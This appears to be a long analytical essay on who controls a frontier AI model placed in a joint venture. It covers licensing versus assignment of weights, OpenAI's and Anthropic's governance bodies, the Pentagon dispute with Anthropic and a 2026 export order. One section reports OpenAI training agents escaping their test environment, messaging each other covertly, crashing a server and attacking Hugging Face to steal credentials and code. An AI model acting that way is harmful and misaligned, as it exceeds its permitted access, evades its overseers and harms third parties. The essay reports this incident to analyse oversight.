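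The nonprofit's 2020 tax return, which the data site Siviq reproduces, gives some idea of how it recorded the exchange. The nonprofit reported total assets of $21.4 million at the end of that year, including about $19.9 million in cash and savings. No other item on the balance sheet reached $1 million, so the nonprofit almost certainly recorded its stake in the partnership at less than that. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) reports that defence lawyers at the 2026 trial put the nonprofit's stake in the for-profit business at roughly $200 billion. A balance sheet entry is not a valuation, and most of the later value came from work done after the transfer. But a contributor in this position could easily have sold too cheaply, and nobody outside the deal could have checked the price from the tax return.

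The return calls the partnership a "controlled affiliate", meaning a company that another company has the power to direct. The nonprofit kept this power by controlling the general partner, the member of a partnership that manages its business. The partnership agreement also put the nonprofit's charitable purposes ahead of profit, and the nonprofit required its contracts with the partnership to be on arm's-length terms or terms better for the nonprofit. The 2021 return, on ProPublica's website, again describes how the nonprofit kept control. When OpenAI announced the partnership, it said that only board members without a financial stake could vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

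The nonprofit could direct the use of the models because it controlled the company that owned them, not because it had contributed the technology. A developer with half the votes in a venture lacks that control, and would be in a much weaker position if it copied only the nonprofit's transfer of assets.

Outsiders soon relied on what the partnership owned. In July 2019 Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion and got an exclusive one-year licence to commercialise one model, which nobody could release as open source during that year. According to the order on FindLaw, both OpenAI entities stated in the agreements that they had authority to enter into them and that the deal would breach no obligation to a third party. An investor that has paid for these assurances has good reason to object if the original contributor later asks for its technology back.

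The nonprofit's control of OpenAI's for-profit business was harder to use than its formal powers suggested. *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* (Murray and Andhov, 2026) recounts how the nonprofit's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. He returned within five days, after pressure from the for-profit's employees and from Microsoft, its main investor. Formal control of a company may be of little use if the people and money it needs can leave.

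Since a reorganisation in October 2025, OpenAI's nonprofit has held 26% of the for-profit company and Microsoft 27%. OpenAI had told the attorney general that the nonprofit would still have sole power to appoint the company's directors and could remove them at any time. The nonprofit therefore has more legal control with about a quarter of the shares than an equal owner would have in a typical joint venture.

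### Why Musk's lawsuit did not settle the matter

Musk, who had given OpenAI about $38 million, sued in August 2024. He argued that he had given the money on condition that OpenAI stay a nonprofit and make its technology open source. Moving the technology and staff to a for-profit company, he argued, betrayed that purpose. OpenAI answered that he had given the money for its general purposes, without those conditions.

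The January 2026 order left this dispute for trial, along with the question of whether Musk had sued in time. For claims with a three-year limit, he was too late if he knew, or should have known, the relevant facts before August 2021. Altman had sent him draft terms for the partnership in August 2018 and a draft of its announcement in March 2019, and Musk answered neither. Musk's side replied that OpenAI had changed gradually and had not revealed how much it was transferring. The judge found no evidence that Altman had told Musk about the transfer of substantially all the assets.

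The nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that both claims before them were too late. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed the claims, as Associated Press' *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports. Because a late claim fails even if the complaint behind it is justified, the jurors did not have to decide whether the transfer broke a charitable trust. Law360 notes that they did not reach the question of Microsoft's role either. Murray and Andhov describe the verdict as "a statement about timing, not purpose". Musk said he would appeal, but they expect an appeal to depend on a narrow legal question, such as when a reasonable person would have realised that OpenAI had changed.

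A ruling on the merits would have been of limited help to joint venture owners, because Musk sued as a donor, not as a shareholder who wanted a model back, and because the judge largely kept evidence about AI safety out of the trial. The case does show that a contributed model can come with disputed promises to outsiders, so a partner should ask the developer for the same assurance that Microsoft received.

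### Whether a board would pay for safety

Owners who want revenue may refuse a safety measure that would cost them a lot of it. Suppose the model earns the venture $200 million a year, and repairing a fault means taking it out of service for two months. That would cost about $33 million in earnings. Both owners would lose money, and their directors may persuade each other that the danger is too unlikely to justify the repair.

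Defenders of the venture's authority can reply that ignoring a danger is also expensive. Murray and Andhov mention a wrongful death suit among dozens of pending cases against OpenAI. In April 2026, Florida's attorney general opened a criminal investigation into the company after prosecutors reviewed chats involving the man accused of a 2025 university shooting, according to Axios' *Elon gets his day in trial against OpenAI* (2026). These cases could lead a board to take complaints seriously, but they are aimed at the company and do not make its directors pay.

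Directors can sometimes be personally liable. In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a shareholder's suit to proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. According to the complaint, the board had no committee or regular process for monitoring food safety. Boeing's directors settled a similar suit for $237.5 million after two 737 MAX crashes. In an equally owned venture, the developer could bring such a claim on the venture's behalf if the partner's directors had ignored its warnings.

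But Delaware courts require bad faith, such as knowingly ignoring signs of danger. A board that reads the engineers' report, discusses it honestly and decides against a two-month stop will usually avoid liability, even if the decision turns out to be wrong. The threat of liability therefore does more to make directors look for dangers than to make them remove the dangers they find. Insurance weakens the threat further, and insurers paid the Boeing settlement.

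Limited liability creates another problem. Suppose the fault has a 2% chance of causing $5 billion of harm, and the venture has net assets of $1.2 billion. The expected harm is $100 million, three times the cost of the repair. But the venture cannot lose more than it has, so its expected loss is only $24 million. Even if every injured person sued and won, the owners would be about $9 million better off without the repair. The developer might still want the repair, because an accident could damage its reputation and its other business, but as a shareholder it too would save money by skipping it.

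## The view that the developer should license the model and keep control

A developer that doubts whether the venture's board would pay for safety can keep that decision for itself. It keeps ownership of the weights and lets the venture use the model under a licence or through hosted access.

### What the developer gains

When a developer transfers a model's weights, much of what it knows about the model stays with its staff, which is a reason to leave decisions about the model to the developer. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, cited this kind of knowledge in January 2026 when he defended limits on how the US military could use Anthropic's model, Claude. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) quotes his email saying that the limits came from understanding the models' "capabilities, edge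 cases, and failure modes", not from second-guessing the military's expertise.

A customer can narrow this gap by testing. According to the same order, the Pentagon and cloud companies tested each new version of Claude before using it, and Anthropic did not run or supervise the tests. Few joint ventures have the resources to do that. The order also describes how, in 2025, the general commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the government and outside partners to make the model usable for the agency's work. Users will often be the first to notice a fault, but they may still need the developer to correct it.

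Hosted access also lets the developer repair the model for every customer at once. Fine-tuning changes a model, so a repair that works on the developer's version may not work on a copy that the venture owns and has fine-tuned. This advantage depends on the developer hosting the model, so a licence under which the venture receives the weights does not provide it, even though the developer still owns them.

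The developer can end a licence on whatever grounds the contract allows. If it has assigned the weights instead, it must either persuade the venture's board to stop using them or buy them back. Capital maintenance rules are less of an obstacle under a licence, because the venture never owned the model. They could still matter if the developer received its shares in exchange for the licence. Ending such a licence early and without compensation would take away something the venture's creditors were relying on, and a court might treat that much like taking back an assigned model without payment. A developer can avoid this problem by paying cash for its shares and licensing the model separately for a fee. In the example with two equal owners, it would need $600 million in cash to keep its half of the venture, or have to accept a smaller stake.

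The developer may also have stronger financial reasons than the board to repair a dangerous model. In the earlier example, a fault had a 2% chance of causing $5 billion of harm, and the developer would save money as a shareholder by skipping the $33 million repair. But if the developer also runs the model, injured people might sue it directly. If courts made it pay the $3.8 billion that the venture could not, its expected loss would rise by $76 million, more than twice the cost of the repair. A developer that had assigned the weights years earlier could more easily argue that the venture was responsible for the accident.

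### What AI companies have done

The best-known recent ventures fit the licensing view, as far as their owners have described them.

| Venture | Ownership | What the developer supplies | Do weights leave its servers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB OAI Japan | OpenAI 50%, SoftBank companies 50% | Business products and a platform for AI agents | Not disclosed, probably not |
| Anthropic's services firm | Not disclosed | Claude and engineers | Not disclosed, probably not |
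| OpenAI's deployment company | Not disclosed | Probably models and engineers | Not disclosed |
| MeetKai and Albania (planned) | Not disclosed | Albanian-language models, infrastructure and training for local staff | Probably, to servers in Albania |

SB OAI Japan packages OpenAI's products with installation and support for Japanese companies. According to SoftBank's *Leveraging OpenAI's Enterprise AI Platform "Frontier"* (2026), SB OAI Japan is building on Frontier, an OpenAI platform that connects AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) to a company's data and systems. The venture also plans to offer its own groups of agents, which it can build on OpenAI's models without holding the weights.

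In May 2026 Anthropic founded a services firm with the investment companies Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Goldman Sachs. The firm will help mid-sized businesses use Claude, and Anthropic's engineers will work inside its team (Goldman Sachs, 2026). The founders said that Claude's capabilities change monthly or even weekly, and that customers' systems have to keep up. A business like this benefits more from a steady supply of new versions than from a copy of the current one, which would soon be out of date.

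Much less is known about OpenAI's deployment company. Aimable's *Two labs, two joint ventures, one bet*, a newsletter from a company that sells a competing product, puts Anthropic's venture at $1.5 billion. It reports that OpenAI's company was raising $4 billion at a $10 billion valuation from TPG, Brookfield, Advent and Bain. The investors would hold 40% if the valuation includes the new money and about 29% if it doesn't. These percentages don't establish who controls the company, because shares can carry unequal votes.

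Governments ask for more control than this arrangement gives them. MeetKai, a Los Angeles company that builds national AI systems, signed a memorandum with Albania's digital agency in July 2026 to plan a joint venture (MeetKai, 2026). The systems would run inside the country and under Albania's control, "from infrastructure and models through implementation". That would be hard to achieve if the weights stayed on MeetKai's servers. But the memorandum is only a plan, and MeetKai would risk less than OpenAI by handing over weights, because it specialises in adapting models and is not a frontier lab.

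The French developer Mistral goes further still in its collaboration with the Saudi company HUMAIN, although this collaboration is not a joint venture. Mistral (2026) describes an approach in which customers can adapt and own models built on open (published) weights. Mistral gives up less by offering this than a lab that keeps its weights secret would, since anyone can already obtain published weights.

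No developer in these cases has announced that it contributed weights in exchange for its shares. Licensing is common elsewhere too. TikTok's American joint venture, for example, licenses its recommendation algorithm from the Chinese company ByteDance. This is good evidence that developers prefer licensing, but weak evidence that they do so for safety. The preference can be explained commercially, since a lab that keeps its weights can also go on selling the same model to everyone else.

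### Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models

Microsoft is the best-documented example of a shareholder with rights to a frontier lab's weights. It invested in OpenAI itself and holds its licence directly from OpenAI, rather than through a company the two own together, so it is not quite a joint venture partner. The arrangement still shows how much control a developer may have to give up when an investor has enough bargaining power.

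The October 2025 terms gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's finished models for longer than to the methods behind them. OpenAI (2025) announced that Microsoft, whose stake was then worth about $135 billion, would keep its intellectual property rights in models and products through 2032. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential development methods, which OpenAI called "research IP", end in 2030 at the latest. The same limit applies to models meant only for internal use or research. For other models, research IP excludes the architecture, the weights, and the code for running and fine-tuning them, and Microsoft keeps its rights to all of these.

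Microsoft therefore has rights to what it would need to run and retrain the models OpenAI sells, and weaker rights to the knowledge of how to build the next one. It is sensible for a developer to seek this division, because models lose value quickly and methods can be useful for much longer. But it does not leave the developer in sole control of the models already in use.

The agreement also restricted OpenAI. In its list of changes to the agreement, the company said it could now release open-weight models that meet certain capability criteria, which suggests that the earlier terms had limited its ability to publish its own weights. A developer that grants broad exclusive rights may need its licensee's consent for decisions about a model it still owns.

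For years the licence also had a cut-off tied to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Willison (2026) traces changes to this clause in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. In 2019 OpenAI said it intended to license only some of its "pre-AGI technologies", and Microsoft's commercial rights were to end once AGI arrived. An undisclosed agreement from 2023 reportedly defined AGI as systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits for OpenAI's earliest investors.

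In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Verification would end Microsoft's exclusive rights and its access to research methods. It would no longer end Microsoft's rights in models, which now also covered models developed after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". If Microsoft used OpenAI's intellectual property to develop AGI before any declaration, limits on computing power would apply to its models, though these limits were far above what developers then used to train leading models.

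The companies changed the terms again six months later. OpenAI (2026) announced in April that Microsoft's licence to models and products would still run through 2032 but no longer be exclusive, and that OpenAI could sell its products through any cloud company. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison reads that phrase as the end of the AGI clause.

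Over seven years, OpenAI seems to have lost a right to cut off its largest outside investor if its technology reached a certain point. The AGI clause was not a safety clause in the ordinary sense, but a developer that wants to end a licence when a model becomes "too dangerous" would face the same difficulty, because a partner with billions at stake will not want the developer alone to decide when that has happened. Making the licence non-exclusive, however, gave OpenAI more freedom to deal with other companies without taking the models away from Microsoft.

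The agreements are not public. The two announcements leave open whether Microsoft must install OpenAI's safety updates, whether it may deploy a fine-tuned version without approval, whether OpenAI can suspend the licence in an emergency, and who decides which guardrails are "appropriate". It is also unclear what became of the expert panel and the research rights after April. Microsoft's case is therefore good evidence that a shareholder can obtain rights to weights by contract, but it gives little indication of who would win a dispute about using them.

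### The risk to the partner

Keeping control may reassure the developer, but it can worry everyone who depends on the model. A partner may spend years building a business around the model, and the developer could then forbid a profitable use, change how the model behaves or stop supplying new versions. The US military made a similar complaint about Anthropic in 2026, and a federal appeals court accepted it.

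As a customer of Anthropic, the Pentagon was in a position similar to that of a joint venture with a licensed copy of a model. It used versions of Claude built for national security work on systems that Anthropic could not access. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. These limits were purely contractual, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted, because Anthropic could neither enforce them technically nor directly see how the military used the model.

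In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree and said other suppliers would never hold a veto over his department. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused, and in early March Hegseth formally designated it a supply chain risk. The Pentagon ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

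Emil Michael, the official who negotiated with Anthropic, gave the reasons in a memorandum. He cited the company's ability to change Claude's guardrails and weights, and warned that it might disable the model or alter its behaviour during a military operation. Michael later said that Anthropic's leaders had stated in a meeting that the Pentagon would have to call in real time for permission to make an exception. Anthropic disputed the account of its intentions. Still, a partner that needs the developer's consent may not get an answer before it has to decide.

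One particularly damaging episode began when an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Michael wrote that this raised doubts about whether the company would make its software stop working. No one disputes that Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to that use. In a joint venture, a developer with the right to switch off the model could cause the same alarm just by asking what the model was doing.

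The United States has two relevant laws on supply chain risk, and Anthropic challenged a designation under each. On 25 September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit ruled against it, two to one, under the broader law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an account on a small news site, reports that the majority held that the law covers the risk that any person, whatever their motive, may manipulate a product to deny its function.

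Anthropic had answered that it has no back door or remote "kill switch". The majority replied that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon cannot use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber". Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the opinion, had pointed to this at the hearing in May. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that he suggested leaving aside the fear of a real-time kill switch, because the government would still worry that the model was unpredictable. The government's lawyer said the main issue was trust and spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines".

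This part of the ruling is the most useful to a partner in a joint venture. A venture with its own copy of the weights can keep running the current model even if the developer disapproves, but it still depends on the developer for successors. Without them, the model may be hard to sell within two years.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She concluded that the law covers only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts, because the words around "manipulate" include "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". A contractor that openly enforces restrictions in its contract is not being subversive or deceptive. She warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

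A federal court in California had ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. It set aside the designation under the other law, section 3252 of the code governing the armed forces, which covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. The judge, Rita Lin, found that the law was aimed at covert acts, not at public disagreement over contract terms. She noted that the government had dropped its original claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation and now relied on the danger of a "poisoned" update. She observed that many software suppliers could attempt that, and that the Pentagon could stop buying from any it did not trust.

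The two courts applied different definitions, and the appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with the California ruling under the narrower one. They disagreed more directly about motive. Judge Lin found that the government unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public statements, while the appeals court found that the Pentagon excluded the company for refusing a contract term.

Both rulings have critics. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who had filed a brief supporting the government, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that the California decision gave too little weight to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful uses. The technology industry association CCIA took the other side after the appeal. Its *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) criticises the ruling for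 widening the meaning of supply chain risk and leaving contractors less certain of their position.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The September ruling still stood in late November.

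Even if the ruling is upheld, it does not make a developer's control a legal defect in an ordinary joint venture. It concerns a law about government purchasing, and the court was reviewing a national security decision. A private partner that fears the developer's influence has no such law to invoke and must protect itself through the contract.

The designation could still hurt a venture that had no part in the dispute. It applies to contractors that build Claude into the Pentagon's systems, so a venture selling such products would lose that business even if its owners got on well. The effects can spread further. According to the California order, more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the US Food and Drug Administration.

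### The developer's reply

Anthropic's strongest answer was technical. The California court found it undisputed that Anthropic could not "access, alter, or shut down" Claude once the military had deployed it. A deployed version does not change on its own. To update it, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the Pentagon can test before deciding whether to use it. On these facts, a partner with its own copy has little reason to fear a sudden shutdown.

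The same facts weaken the safety case for licensing. If Anthropic cannot shut down a deployed model, it cannot stop a dangerous one either, and if every update has to pass the customer's tests, it cannot repair all copies at once. A developer that delivers the weights and keeps ownership can refuse permission, sue for breach and withhold the next version, but the partner decides what runs today. Under hosted access, the developer can stop or repair the model, so the partner's fear of a shutdown is justified. No form of licence lets the developer shut down the model in an emergency and also assures the partner that nobody else can halt its business.

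A developer can also reply that assignment would only move the risk. The appeals court was concerned with whoever trains the next version, and after an assignment that might be the venture's own engineers or an outside supplier. They could also introduce a hidden fault, and might have less experience of finding one. This is a fair reply to the claim that ownership makes a model predictable, but a weaker one to a partner who wants a say in who trains it.

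Anthropic also stressed that it had stated its restrictions openly and had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. That is a reasonable answer to a customer with alternatives, but less comforting to a partner that has put $600 million into a venture whose only product is the developer's model. Such a partner would also want a minimum term, a promise of new versions, and narrow grounds for suspension. It might ask for a copy of the weights in case the developer fails, although insolvency can put the licence in doubt.

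## The view that a safety body or a government must be able to overrule the owners

The third view is that a safety body or a government must be able to overrule the owners on whether the model is too dangerous to run, because most of the people a dangerous model could harm own no part of the venture or the developer. Under the other two views, someone who earns money from the model makes that decision.

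### Why the owners' interests are not enough

The threat of lawsuits gives the owners a reason to protect outsiders, but only up to the amount they can pay. In the earlier example, where the expected harm was $100 million, a developer did better by paying for the repair if injured people could sue it. Suppose instead that the fault has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, perhaps by helping someone start an epidemic. The expected harm is still $100 million, but a developer with assets of $100 billion cannot lose more than that, so its expected loss is only $10 million. Its half of the $33 million repair would cost $16.5 million, so it saves money by leaving the fault alone.

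A contract between the owners does not solve this problem, because its safety clauses protect the people at risk only while at least one owner wants to enforce them. If the developer promises its partner that it will repair dangerous faults, the partner can release it from the promise, and will be tempted to when the repair would cost them both money. The people at risk did not sign the contract and usually cannot enforce it.

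Competition makes the owners less willing to stop. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, point out that each AI company can slow its own work but not its rivals', so they may all move faster than any of them thinks wise. They define control as the ability of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and step in while doing so can still change the outcome. By this definition, someone who can only audit or warn has no control. They conclude that outsiders at most labs today can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything.

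These arguments are good reasons to consider letting someone else overrule the owners, but they do not establish who that should be. The bodies that have tried so far are governments and nonprofits or trusts attached to the developer.

### What OpenAI agreed with California

In 2024 OpenAI planned to end its nonprofit's oversight of the for-profit business. It changed the plan after the attorneys general of Delaware and California intervened. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

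The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI's nonprofit contains the main terms. The for-profit business became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit appoints and removes the company's directors, and the company needs the nonprofit's written approval before it changes its mission or makes "any sale of material assets". The nonprofit keeps these rights as long as it holds a special class of shares, and only its own board can decide to give them up.

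On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only its mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, not the financial interests of stockholders. If OpenAI were the developer in the earlier example, its directors would have to disregard the roughly $17 million cost of its half of the repair. The rule is less strict than it looks, because a director could still argue that OpenAI needs the income to pursue its mission.

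The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee reviews how OpenAI develops and deploys its models. It can require measures to reduce a risk, "up to and including halting the release" of a model, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. A separate contract between the nonprofit and the company gives the committee the right to approve the company's actions on safety. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits only on the nonprofit's board, but he may attend the company's board meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

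### The committee's record

Kolter described the committee's work under oath in May 2026, during the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers who criticised the restructuring, quotes his testimony in a review of OpenAI's compliance. He said that the committee had twice formally requested a delay of a model, that its requests for more data had delayed others, and that nobody had pushed back. The testimony is good evidence that the committee can delay a release, but it does not show what would happen if the company resisted or if a delay cost a great deal of money.

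A more difficult test came that summer, when OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Not For Private Gain's account, based largely on OpenAI's own reports, includes these events:

- May: agents that OpenAI was training found a way onto the internet. By 12 May, agents working on separate tasks were exchanging messages on a board they had improvised.
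- 27 June: staff linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity test, but advised that stopping the test "was not required".
- 4 July: the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed cybersecurity tests three days later.
- Mid-July: about 700 agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, stealing credentials and copying private code. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible.
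- 21 July: OpenAI disclosed the incident.

Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings. OpenAI said afterwards that the committee would oversee its investigation. Either the committee knew of the warnings and misjudged the danger when it let the tests continue, or nobody told it and its formal powers were of little use. The second seems more likely. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that a UN scientific panel found that OpenAI's engineers had seen unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its significance until July. The committee could hardly have stopped something that the engineers did not recognise as dangerous.

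The incident also happened during testing, before any release. The memorandum gives the committee oversight of model development as well as deployment, but it mentions a power to halt only releases. Whether the committee could order OpenAI to end a training run or a test depends on what counts as a "mitigation measure". The answer may be in the contract between the nonprofit and the company or in the 2024 resolution that set out the committee's authority, but OpenAI has published neither.

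In a joint venture, too, a power to halt a model's release can come too late, because the model has often been on sale for months before the developer contributes it. The committee would need a power to withdraw the model, which the memorandum does not mention.

### Whether the committee could reach a venture's model

No court or attorney general appears to have applied the memorandum to a joint venture, so the answers here are interpretations of its text.

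The committee oversees OpenAI and its "controlled affiliates". The memorandum does not define that term, but control usually means the power to direct a company, whether through votes, a contract or other means. If OpenAI had three of the six directors in an equally owned venture, it could block decisions but not make them alone, so the venture would probably not be a controlled affiliate.

If OpenAI's chair had a casting vote, or a management contract put OpenAI in charge of daily business, the venture would probably count as under OpenAI's control. Some laws define control more broadly. Section 203 of Delaware's General Corporation Law, which deals with takeovers, presumes that the owner of 20% of a company's voting stock controls it, unless someone proves otherwise. The committee's lawyers could cite that definition, but a court would have little reason to apply a takeover rule to safety.

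The committee can still act through OpenAI. If OpenAI hosts the model, the committee can require it to repair the model or stop serving it, whoever controls the venture. This is probably the case for SB OAI Japan, OpenAI's venture with SoftBank. If the venture has its own copy under a licence, the committee can require OpenAI to use its rights under the licence, for example by suspending it. After an outright assignment, OpenAI has little leverage beyond its votes and any rights it reserved. Its votes also give it less control than they appear to, because the directors it appointed owe their duties to the venture and could not simply follow the committee's instructions.

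The committee therefore has its best chance to intervene before the weights leave OpenAI. Handing a model to another company is arguably a form of deployment, so the committee could refuse to approve the transfer or attach conditions to it.

The nonprofit's board might have a say at that point too, since the company needs its consent to sell material assets. Assigning the model in exchange for shares is probably a sale, even though no cash changes hands, but granting a non-exclusive licence probably isn't, because OpenAI keeps the model and can still license it to others. It is harder to tell whether one model is "material". The memorandum compares the assets with those of the company and its subsidiaries "taken as a whole". The nonprofit's 26% stake was worth close to $200 billion in September 2026, which put the whole company at about $770 billion. A $600 million model would be less than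 a tenth of 1% of that. But if most of OpenAI's sales depended on that model, its price would understate its importance.

| What OpenAI gives the venture | Does the nonprofit have to consent? | What can the committee do afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Probably not | Require OpenAI to repair or stop the model |
| Non-exclusive licence with delivery | Probably not | Require OpenAI to use its rights under the licence |
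| Exclusive licence to its leading model | Possibly | The same |
| Assignment of an older or specialised model | Probably not | Require OpenAI to use its votes and reserved rights |
| Assignment of its leading model | Probably | The same |

The venture would probably not need the nonprofit's consent if it later sold an assigned model to someone else. The consent right covers the company and its subsidiaries, and a venture in which OpenAI holds only half the votes is not normally a subsidiary. OpenAI's three directors could block the sale, but the nonprofit would have to rely on them to do it.

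California's attorney general might not hear of an assignment in advance. The nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change of mission, a weakening of its special shares or a move out of California. That list does not include asset sales, although senior managers must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter. The partner is not a party to the memorandum, so the attorney general could not use it to make the partner stop a model.

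### What Anthropic's trust could do

Anthropic also has a body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, that is meant to put the company's mission ahead of its investors. The trust's main power is to choose directors, and the terms changed in 2026 as the company prepared to sell shares to the public. The trust has no committee that approves releases.

According to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the trust holds a single share, which elects a majority of Anthropic's board. The share has no expiry date and no claim on profits. A company owned by the seven founders holds another single share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on almost everything else stockholders decide. In October, four of the trust's five seats were filled, by the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a physicist, and Ben Bernanke,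 the former chairman of the Federal Reserve.

The trustees would have to work through two boards to affect a model in a joint venture. Suppose they think a model Anthropic assigned to an equally owned venture has become dangerous. They can ask Anthropic's directors to act, and replace the ones they elected if those directors refuse. The directors can then tell Anthropic's managers to press for a shutdown at the venture, where Anthropic has three of six votes. If the partner's directors disagree, the model keeps running. The trustees could do much more about a model that Anthropic hosts, because Anthropic's board could order it offline without the venture's agreement, though doing so might breach a contract.

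The trust may not always have a working majority on Anthropic's own board. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the LessWrong forum, describes the board on 7 October. The trust was entitled to fill four of the seven seats, but one of those four was vacant, so it had chosen three of the six directors. Under the company's charter at the time, the chief executive could break a tie.

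Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that the trust can also block company decisions. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by the trust's designers and published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, says that Anthropic must give the trust advance notice of certain key actions. Assigning a leading model to the venture might be such an action. But these rights cover only what Anthropic does, so they would help little once the venture owned the model.

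Other people can overrule the trust, though accounts differ on who. In June, Fortune (2026) described a paper that rates Anthropic's structure above OpenAI's but notes that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors can end the trust. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the company's October filing that the founders and employees together can overrule it. The trust agreement is not public. Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body but not a safety body, which seems fair. Over several years the trust can influence who runs Anthropic, but it is badly suited to stopping a particular model in an emergency.

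### The American order of June 2026

Governments can overrule a developer much faster. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched its model Fable 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter restricting the use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that Anthropic offered to a smaller group. No foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could use either model anywhere in the world without a government licence. The company had less than 90 minutes to comply, according to Gizmodo. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it cut off everyone.

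The government and Anthropic disagreed about how dangerous the weakness in Fable's safeguards was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) relates the government's account, which came from David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. In that account, a partner trusted by both sides, reportedly Amazon, had shown how to get round the safeguards in a way that could help someone build a cyber weapon. The government asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company had seen only a narrow technique that exposed a few minor flaws, which other public models could find too. Anthropic obeyed the order but argued that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt all new releases of frontier models.

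Lutnick used export control law, which lets the Commerce Department restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. His letter was an "is informed" notice, which requires one company to get a licence from then on, without any public process. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

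The law probably does not extend this far. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a person who sends a question to a hosted model never receives its weights, architecture or code, and that the department had earlier treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. The letter also cited a regulation on military intelligence users in a defined group of countries, including Russia and China, but it applied to foreigners from every country. The government could reply that users can copy much of what a model can do by training another model on its answers. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June.

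The dispute ended before the legal question was settled. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes how the department let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 in late June. The department withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Anthropic added filters to block more cybersecurity tasks and planned to let the government test future models before their release. Neither side made clear which change had persuaded the government.

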